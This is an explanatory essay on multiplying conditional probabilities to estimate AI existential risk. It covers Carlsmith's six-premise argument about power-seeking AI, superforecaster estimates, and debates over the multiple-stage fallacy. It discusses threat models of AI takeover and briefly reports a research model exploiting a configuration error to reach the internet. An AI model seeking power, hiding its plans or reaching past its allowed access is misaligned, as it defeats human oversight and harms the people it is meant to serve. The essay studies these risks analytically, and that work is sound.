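Two things can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. If it rains on 30% of days and a bus is late on 20%, both happen on at most 20% of days. The exact figure depends on how rain affects the bus. It is 6% if rain makes no difference, and 12% if the bus is late on 40% of rainy days.

The chain rule covers any number of conditions:

$$P(A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1}).$$

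The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. For the bus, the rule gives 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. Multiplying 30% by the bus's overall 20% would give 6%, half the right answer.

Splitting a condition into smaller ones doesn't make the event any less likely. Suppose the bus is late in the rain only when traffic is heavy. If traffic is heavy on 80% of rainy days and the bus is late on half of those, the three factors are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, and the product is still 12%.

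### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith uses the chain rule to estimate the probability that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. The table gives the probability of each premise if the earlier ones are true, and the last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

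| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build, at a feasible cost, systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
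| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a point or two for similar disasters that don't quite fit the premises.

His third premise is uncertain because developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, and he expects testing to expose many of the systems that would. This is easier than building a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, which he expects to be very hard.

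He also sees a large gap between the fourth premise, a trillion-dollar failure, and the fifth, humanity's permanent loss of power. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Societies can survive damage on that scale and then act to prevent more. By his figures, the failure is two and a half times as likely as the loss of power.

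The argument requires agents but not a sudden jump, though a gradual takeoff makes the fifth premise less likely. A single probability for that premise can average over sudden and gradual takeoffs. For instance, if takeoff had a 20% chance of being sudden, and the premise had a 60% chance of being true after a sudden takeoff and a 35% chance after a gradual one, its overall probability would be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.4, which matches Carlsmith's 40%.

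Small changes to the probabilities compound quickly. If he lowered all six by a fifth, so that 65% became 52%, for example, the product would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Other people's numbers

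Shah put his own numbers into the argument before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. He was somewhat more optimistic about possible remedies.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, how likely the same premises were. Carlsmith reports their answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). They were more confident than he was about the first three premises, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but much less confident about the last three, at 25%, 5% and 40%. Their first three estimates multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, while their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

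So the superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that developers would have strong incentives to build agents and would struggle to make them safe, but they didn't expect those agents to take over. Their 40% for the sixth premise reflects a different disagreement, about whether a future controlled by AI systems would be bad, which Carlsmith considers largely ethical. Even without that premise, their probability that humanity loses power is a tenth of his.

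Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives 0.2%, but their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Some of the gap may arise because each figure is the median, or middle, answer to one question, and a different person can give that answer each time. Some critics attribute the gap to the method itself, which they think biases estimates downwards.

A long list of conditions can also produce a high number. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* (2026), a forum post, multiplies the chances that each of 11 reasons for optimism fails and gets 42%, which requires an average of about 92% per step. The blogger then gives 60% of the weight to a recent superforecaster median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, which lowers the final figure to 17.4%. A year earlier, the same 11 steps gave 37.5%, which the blogger cut to 3.4%. The year's events changed the product only a little, and most of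 the rise in the final figure came from the blogger's decision to trust the product more.

It is hard to know how far to trust superforecasters on this subject. The blogger notes that they had given AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. This is a good reason to doubt their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to doubt their views on whether people could contain a dangerous system, where they disagree most with Carlsmith.

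### How the estimate rises as agents arrive

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. As he explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), a 5% risk overall, with a 65% chance that the systems become possible, implies a risk of only about 8% if they do. When he imagined facing machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than an 8% risk would justify.

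The figure also changes without any change of mind as the premises come true. If the first two are settled, only the other four remain:

$$0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.099.$$

The original 5% therefore becomes about 10%. This happens to match the revised estimate, but the revised estimate still allows for the possibility that the systems never arrive. If Carlsmith had kept the probabilities of his first two premises and raised only the others, treating those two as certain would raise his revised estimate from 10% to about 19%.

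*Predictable updating about AI risk* explains this kind of rise with an example from Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign after the first mile. Most likely they will see no sign and their risk will rise to 10%, although they will have learned nothing about the waterfall's size.

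Carlsmith's original figures implied a 52% chance that both of the first two premises would turn out true, which would raise the risk to about 10%, and a 48% chance that at least one would turn out false, which would mostly remove this particular danger. Anyone who accepted his 5% estimate of the overall risk should therefore have thought it slightly more likely than not that they would become more worried.

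Nobody should think it more than 10% likely that their estimate of the risk will later grow tenfold. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never raise it to 1%. Carlsmith applies this to Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad later called even that too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk is sound methodology.

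To reach one in five million with six premises, a sceptic would have to give them an average probability of about 8%. If the first two came true, the other four would have to average about 2% to keep the same estimate. So once capable agents arrived, the sceptic would have to rely much more heavily on the claim that people could control them.

### Whether the systems of 2026 settle the first two premises

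Carlsmith defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, well enough to automate those tasks almost fully. His examples include scientific research, military strategy, persuasion and hacking. Hacking is a strong candidate for a task where AI already meets this standard, given the nearly one thousand Linux flaws that OpenAI's system found and the attack on Hugging Face. Finding flaws at that rate is probably beyond any human team. According to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, the American government temporarily restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June because it feared foreign adversaries would use them for cyberattacks. It is harder to tell from these cases whether AI can also plan and run an entire operation better than the best human hackers.

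Carlsmith sets a fairly low bar for agentic planning, which is roughly what makes a system an agent. The system's objectives can come from a user and end with the task. Even AlphaGo qualifies, and the agents that companies now sell to write and test software almost certainly do too. A language model that only drafts a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions.

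A stricter definition would leave this open. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) breaks the same danger into different conditions, including that systems pursue goals consistently over long periods. There is some reason to doubt that present systems meet that standard, because models failed erratically on longer tasks in the experiments.

Strategic awareness is the least settled of the three properties. Language models can discuss what a system could do with more power, but strategic awareness also requires using this understanding in plans. The OpenAI research model that exploited a configuration error to reach the internet showed some grasp of its surroundings. However, an agent can get past a barrier to its task without any broader idea of what power over people would bring.

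The systems of 2026 come close to having all three properties but don't clearly have them. The first premise requires only that such systems become possible by 2070. That is more than four decades away, so a probability much below 95% would be odd.

The second premise also looks very likely, since developers are already competing to sell agents and large companies are expanding their use of them. It could still be false if another kind of system, perhaps one without strategic awareness, did the same work better by the time developers could build agents with all three properties. If both premises are 95% likely, multiplying them by Carlsmith's other four figures gives a total of 8.9%, compared with 9.9% if both are certain. That difference is very small next to the uncertainty about the other four figures.

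Those four figures might also need to change. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise allowed for decades of progress in controlling what AI systems aim for. If dangerous systems arrive in the 2020s, developers will have had much less time to learn. On the other hand, his fourth premise assumes that people fail to respond adequately to early warnings, and the pauses of 2026 show that companies respond at least sometimes. The forum post's blogger became more hopeful for this reason. But a series of small incidents before AI can do most AI research does not rule out a sudden jump in danger afterwards, so the blogger goes too far in saying that the past year disproved one.

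### One route and the total risk

Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power. Someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or accidentally release one that nobody would have chosen to use. A system without all three properties might also seek power. His estimate leaves out misuse by people, which Hadshar lists as a separate pathway to catastrophe, along with dangers from the interaction of many systems.

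Sceptics often calculate a low probability for the worst case and mistake it for the probability of any catastrophe. Some defenders of the worst case make a similar mistake when they argue for all its conditions, as if there would be no danger without a sudden takeoff.

Finding the total risk requires a list of cases that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Multiplying each case's probability by the risk in that case gives its contribution, and the contributions add up to the total. The following numbers are invented for illustration. They apply only if superintelligence arrives, and they cover every kind of catastrophe, including those from misuse and a gradual loss of control.

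| Case | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, agent | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Gradual, agent | 65% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Sudden, not an agent | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Gradual, not an agent | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Total | 100% | | about 14.6% |

A sceptic who multiplies only the conditions of the worst case can miss nearly half the risk. Suppose takeoff has a 20% chance of being sudden, a sudden takeoff has a 75% chance of producing an agent, and such an agent has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk from sudden agents is then 7.5%, but the total risk in this example is nearly twice as high because gradual agents add almost as much. They are one-fifth as likely to cause a catastrophe as sudden agents, but more than four times as likely to arise.

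Suppose new evidence makes a sudden takeoff seem less likely, and half the probability of the first case moves to gradual agents. The first case then contributes 3.75% and gradual agents contribute 7.25%, so the total falls only to about 11.6%. If a sudden takeoff to an agent were impossible and all 15% moved to gradual agents, the total would still be about 8.6%.

By the table's estimates, halving the risk from sudden agents would lower the total risk by 3.75 percentage points, and halving the risk from gradual agents would lower it by 3.25. A government that prepared only for an overnight takeover, because it is the most frightening case, would neglect a problem nearly as large.

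Different numbers would change these conclusions. If gradual agents carried a risk of only 1%, the total would be about 8.7%, and most of it would come from the first case. Someone who believes that people can reliably correct agents in a gradual takeoff therefore has good reason to concentrate on whether a sudden takeoff is likely. But a low probability for the worst case is not evidence that gradual agents would be safe.

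### What a sceptic may conclude

If the individual probabilities are sound, a low product is a good reason to doubt the particular story it describes, and it makes near certainty about that story harder to defend. To give Carlsmith's argument a 90% chance, for example, someone would have to give its six premises an average probability of more than 98%. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt, because his scenario strikes him as very specific and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which may have influenced his judgment.

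Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises, so halving any one of them halves the risk from the route he describes. A government could therefore lower that risk without preventing all six. It could reduce the incentives to build agents, support research that makes them easier to control, or improve its ability to contain the ones that go wrong.

But each condition can be likely even when the product is low. Ten conditions with a 75% chance each have a product of under 6%. The danger could also remain after 2070 even if the estimate for that date is low. Carlsmith's 5% is low partly because the systems might arrive later. The superforecasters gave his whole argument a 1% chance by 2070, but they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrived by 2070.

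Whether 5% is low depends on what is at stake. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post where Carlsmith shared his report, pointed out that the figure amounts to about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought that seemed very confident. A company might accept a 5% chance that a new product will fail, but hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

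## Whether multiplying conditions gives estimates that are too low

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to reach about 5%. Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who work this way usually end up with a number that is too low. He accepts the chain rule, but thinks people tend to put the wrong numbers into it and to include conditions that the event doesn't need.

### Donald Trump's six stages

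His example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's six stages: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and multiplying 50% by itself for six stages gives about 1.6%.

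By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination.

Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that make such estimates too low. People judge the later stages without considering what it would imply if the earlier ones had happened. They treat every stage as necessary, even when the outcome might be reached without it. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so each extra stage lowers the product. He thinks Silver mainly made the first mistake, by picturing the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates instead of a Trump who had already won several states.

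Arbital adds that the sixth stage proved unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention. Treating an unnecessary stage as required can make an estimate much too low. Suppose Trump had a 50% chance of winning enough delegates outright and, if he fell short, a 50% chance of winning a contested convention. His chance of the nomination would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Multiplying the two numbers, as though he had to pass both stages, gives 25%.

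The example proves less than Yudkowsky suggests. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, so Trump's victory alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong. Traders in the markets also knew how easily he had passed the first four stages, while Silver in 2015 could only suppose that he had passed them somehow. Replacing Silver's combined 25% for the last two stages with 74% raises the estimate only to 4.6%. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the forum MetaFilter, quotes Silver's later view that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. He would have had to give each stage about 70% to get 12%.

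Silver may have first decided that Trump would lose and then listed the ways it could happen, rather than getting his 2% from the stages. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes his admission that the early forecasts weren't based on a statistical model, and Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* quotes his prediction that the campaign would fail "by one means or another".

### Conditions with a common cause

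Six conditions with a 70% chance each have a 12% chance of all coming true, if they are independent. But suppose that in half of possible worlds each condition is 95% likely, and in the other half each is 45% likely. Each is still 70% likely overall, yet the chance of all six is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.95^6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.45^6 \approx 37\%.$$

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster raises the later probabilities correctly. When the first condition comes true, the probability of the favourable kind of world rises from 50% to 68%. The second condition is then 79% likely, and the remaining four are 86%, 90%, 93% and 94% likely if the conditions before them also come true. A forecaster who knew to raise the numbers but raised them only half as far would get about 22%. Yudkowsky suspects that most people do something like this, because an imagined surprise changes their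 minds less than a real one.

Carlsmith's premises probably have common causes too. If companies release power-seeking systems despite early warnings, that suggests people are bad at responding to this kind of danger, so they will probably be bad at containing it too. But one premise can make another less likely. For example, a trillion-dollar failure would push governments to act before people permanently lost power. A forecaster who ignores these connections could get an estimate that is too high or too low.

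### Reluctance to be nearly certain

Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and someone divides it into ten equally likely steps that must all happen. Each step then needs a probability of about 99%. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step will get at most 35% for the event, or 12% with twenty steps. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to do this, since they have learned to distrust anyone who claims to be 99% sure.

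One commenter on his post was more worried about people who trust badly thought-out models too much. Another replied that multiplying cautious estimates produces that kind of overconfidence, because the final probability is extreme. This seems right, since a forecaster who gives a modest-sounding 80% to each of twenty required steps is almost 99% sure that the event won't happen.

### Soares and Carlsmith with three premises

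Redoing an estimate with fewer steps is one way to test whether the number of steps made it low. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises: that developers can build the dangerous kind of agent by 2070, that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use, and that unsafe ones then disempower humanity. He still got about 5%. This is some evidence that using six steps had not lowered his estimate, though he already knew the six-step result when he chose the probabilities for the shorter version.

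In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was a little low, partly because he had answered quickly and had probably not allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy. He also expected some catastrophes to happen without meeting one of the conditions, for example if a company released a dangerous system by accident.

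Once the systems are possible, the risk is 90% by Soares's numbers and about 8% by Carlsmith's. A reluctance to say 95% can't explain a gap that large across two steps. The two disagree about what such systems could do. Soares expects that a system that thinks deeply enough will be able to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, perhaps by designing microscopic machines, and that this ability will arrive abruptly. He says that someone who gets 90% of the way to understanding how the machines would work can't build machines with 90% of the effect.

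Carlsmith replied that the first planes flew only short distances and then improved, and that an almost successful version of the technology might already be very useful. He found another of Soares's comparisons more convincing: 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds can't.

Carlsmith also asked how Soares's odds would change if takeoff were slower or a decisive advantage harder to get. This is a good way to handle dependence, because abrupt change would make the systems harder both to make safe and to stop. Someone who doubts that change would be abrupt should therefore lower both of Soares's later numbers together. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if the systems arrived after 2070.

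### Whether safety is the unlikely outcome

In 2022, Soares applied the argument about multiple conditions to survival instead of ruin. He put the chance of ruin above 90% and said that survival required many things to go right. A leading developer would need a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers would have to foresee every lethal problem, managers would have to tell real solutions from false ones, and governments would have to avoid interfering. Failing at any one of these could be enough to cause ruin.

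Any event that needs several conditions can be described as conjunctive or disjunctive. If a catastrophe requires A, B and C, then avoiding it requires only that one of them fail. The choice of description doesn't change the size of the risk. It also doesn't settle which conditions will hold unless somebody intervenes, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

The reverse argument can lead to the same mistakes, as suggested by the title of the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. Suppose humanity needs five successes to survive, and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is about 3%. But suppose each success has a 90% chance in a world with competent institutions and a 10% chance in a world without them. If both worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival is about 30%.

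Soares anticipated this objection. He agreed that the successes are correlated through humanity's general competence, and that no list of problems could push the chance of survival below the chance that he was underestimating that competence. But he thought he was probably right, and cited the American government's response to Covid-19. His pessimism therefore depends heavily on this one judgment, and only a little on the length of the list. He also allowed that a good enough technical solution might make good coordination unnecessary, so some items on his list may be optional.

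MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI that could do science and engineering would have many advantages over people, including faster thinking and greater mathematical ability, and that any one of them might be enough for it to outperform humans quickly. However, these advantages could all fail together if slow experiments held back a science.

### Why divide a claim at all?

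Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, which Kaufman got by multiplying about 30 probabilities. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thinks forecasters have little to go on when they estimate something large and uncertain as a whole, and that going through the steps helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about how a project will go.

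A commenter on Yudkowsky's post still found a weakness in Kaufman's numbers. Those numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also raise the chance that somebody had worked out how to revive people. A forecaster would have to consider such changes for each of the 30 steps.

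Refusing to divide a claim also has risks, because a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda, who had been a student activist. Most people they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake when they gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States than other forecasters gave to a break in relations for any reason.

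The worst case is also a detailed story, in which a machine redesigns itself, hides its plans and defeats humanity within weeks. This is easier to picture than "people lose control of AI somehow", but listing the conditions makes it obvious that the detailed story must be less likely.

But listing the ways something could happen also seems to make it feel more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. A long list of ways AI could go wrong may therefore make people too pessimistic, and a long list of ways to prevent a catastrophe may make them too optimistic.

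### Five ways to avoid disaster

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a list of the second kind in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He described five ways humanity might avoid losing everything to misaligned AI. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier ways have failed.

| Way to avoid disaster | Chance that it works | Risk left |
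|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better ways to make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog regards a 2.6% chance of disaster as an insane risk to take, but it is far below the near certainty claimed in the book. He calculates that even a 90% chance of failure at each stage would give only a 59% chance of disaster. A commenter objected that if he was wrong about one stage, he was probably wrong about others too. Bentham's Bulldog already knew about this problem, called the multiple-stage fallacy, and denied committing it because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed.

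Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replies in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying this is not enough. He notes that several reasons for optimism at the third stage repeat ones from the second. If training an AI on human approval has already failed to make it safe, a forecaster can't count more of the same kind of training as a new reason for hope.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 75% chance that making AI safe is easy, in which case ordinary training and better methods each have a 90% chance of working. Otherwise it is hard, and each has a 10% chance. Before anyone tries, each has a 70% chance overall, the figure Bentham's Bulldog gives for both. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that better methods will work drops to 30%. That change alone raises his final risk estimate from 2.6%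 to 6%. He could fairly answer that his second 70% already assumes that ordinary training has failed, but then he must think that whatever made it fail would have little effect on better methods.

Harms also divides the fourth stage into steps. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of all five is about 33%, not 60%. But Harms's list has the same weakness as the others, because governments that had noticed the danger, united and won would probably be much more than 80% likely to impose a ban.

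His best objection is that the 2.6% doesn't measure what the book claims. The book claims that everyone will die *if* someone builds superintelligence with present methods, and it calls for a ban so that nobody does. The chance that people never build it, or that a frightening incident makes them stop, is therefore no reason to doubt the claim. Without those two stages, Bentham's Bulldog's own numbers give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%, which is still far from certainty but nearly three times the original estimate.

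The 2.6% estimate also leaves out some dangers. Harms mentions deliberate misuse, a gradual loss of human influence, and a single rogue system that defeats many safe ones because attack is easier than defence. Bentham's Bulldog had separately given about an 8% chance that AI would be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so he did not mean 2.6% as the total risk.

The choice of stages is partly arbitrary. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the same book using three questions instead of five stages. Someone who had no idea and answered 50% every time would get a risk of 12.5% from the three questions and 3.1% from the five stages.

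Harms uses a similar trick to produce a frightening number. To survive the next hundred years with superintelligence, humanity has to survive each one of them. If a 99% chance of survival seems reasonable for any single year, the chance of disaster over the century is 63%. Hardly anyone has a view about 2093 in particular, so the guess for that year adds no information, but it still raises the estimated risk.

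### Whether products are too low in practice

Yudkowsky's two examples show that multiplying stages can go wrong, but not that it usually does. One is a single election, and the other is a cryonics forecast that nobody can check yet. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, remembered that the top forecasters divided questions into stages all the time and that nobody thought the method inaccurate. This is only one person's recollection, but it is about people whose forecasts had been checked against events.

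The superforecasters' direct estimate for Carlsmith's argument differed from the product of their separate answers, but the difference doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

Researchers could test this by taking a thousand questions that will have answers within a year, asking half the forecasters for a single probability and asking the rest to multiply the probabilities of separate stages. If multiplying produces estimates that are too low, events that the second group puts at 5% will happen clearly more often than 5% of the time. Yudkowsky cites no test of this kind. His explanation of why people go wrong is plausible, but there is little evidence that their estimates are usually too low.

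### Making a fairer estimate

A forecaster can guard against most of these mistakes with a few checks:

1. Estimate the whole event before listing any stages. If the product is much lower, find the stage that causes the difference before trusting either number.
2. Describe how the earlier stages came true before judging the next one. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, this means imagining a year in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and asking what governments have done about it.
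3. Check whether the event could happen without each stage, and add the probability of any route that skips one.
4. Merge some stages and estimate again. Bentham's Bulldog's two 70% chances of making AI safe amount to a 91% chance that one of them works. If he would not have said 91% when asked directly, at least one of the 70% figures is too high.
5. Estimate the chance of safety in the same way. If the conditions for a catastrophe multiply to 5% and the conditions for safety multiply to 10%, the missing 85% shows that something is wrong with at least one of the lists.
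6. When experts disagree, average their final estimates and not their answers to each stage. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 1%, then decides that there is a 2% chance that the right figure is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero. The average is 1.5%, so even slight trust in a pessimist can outweigh much more trust in an optimist.
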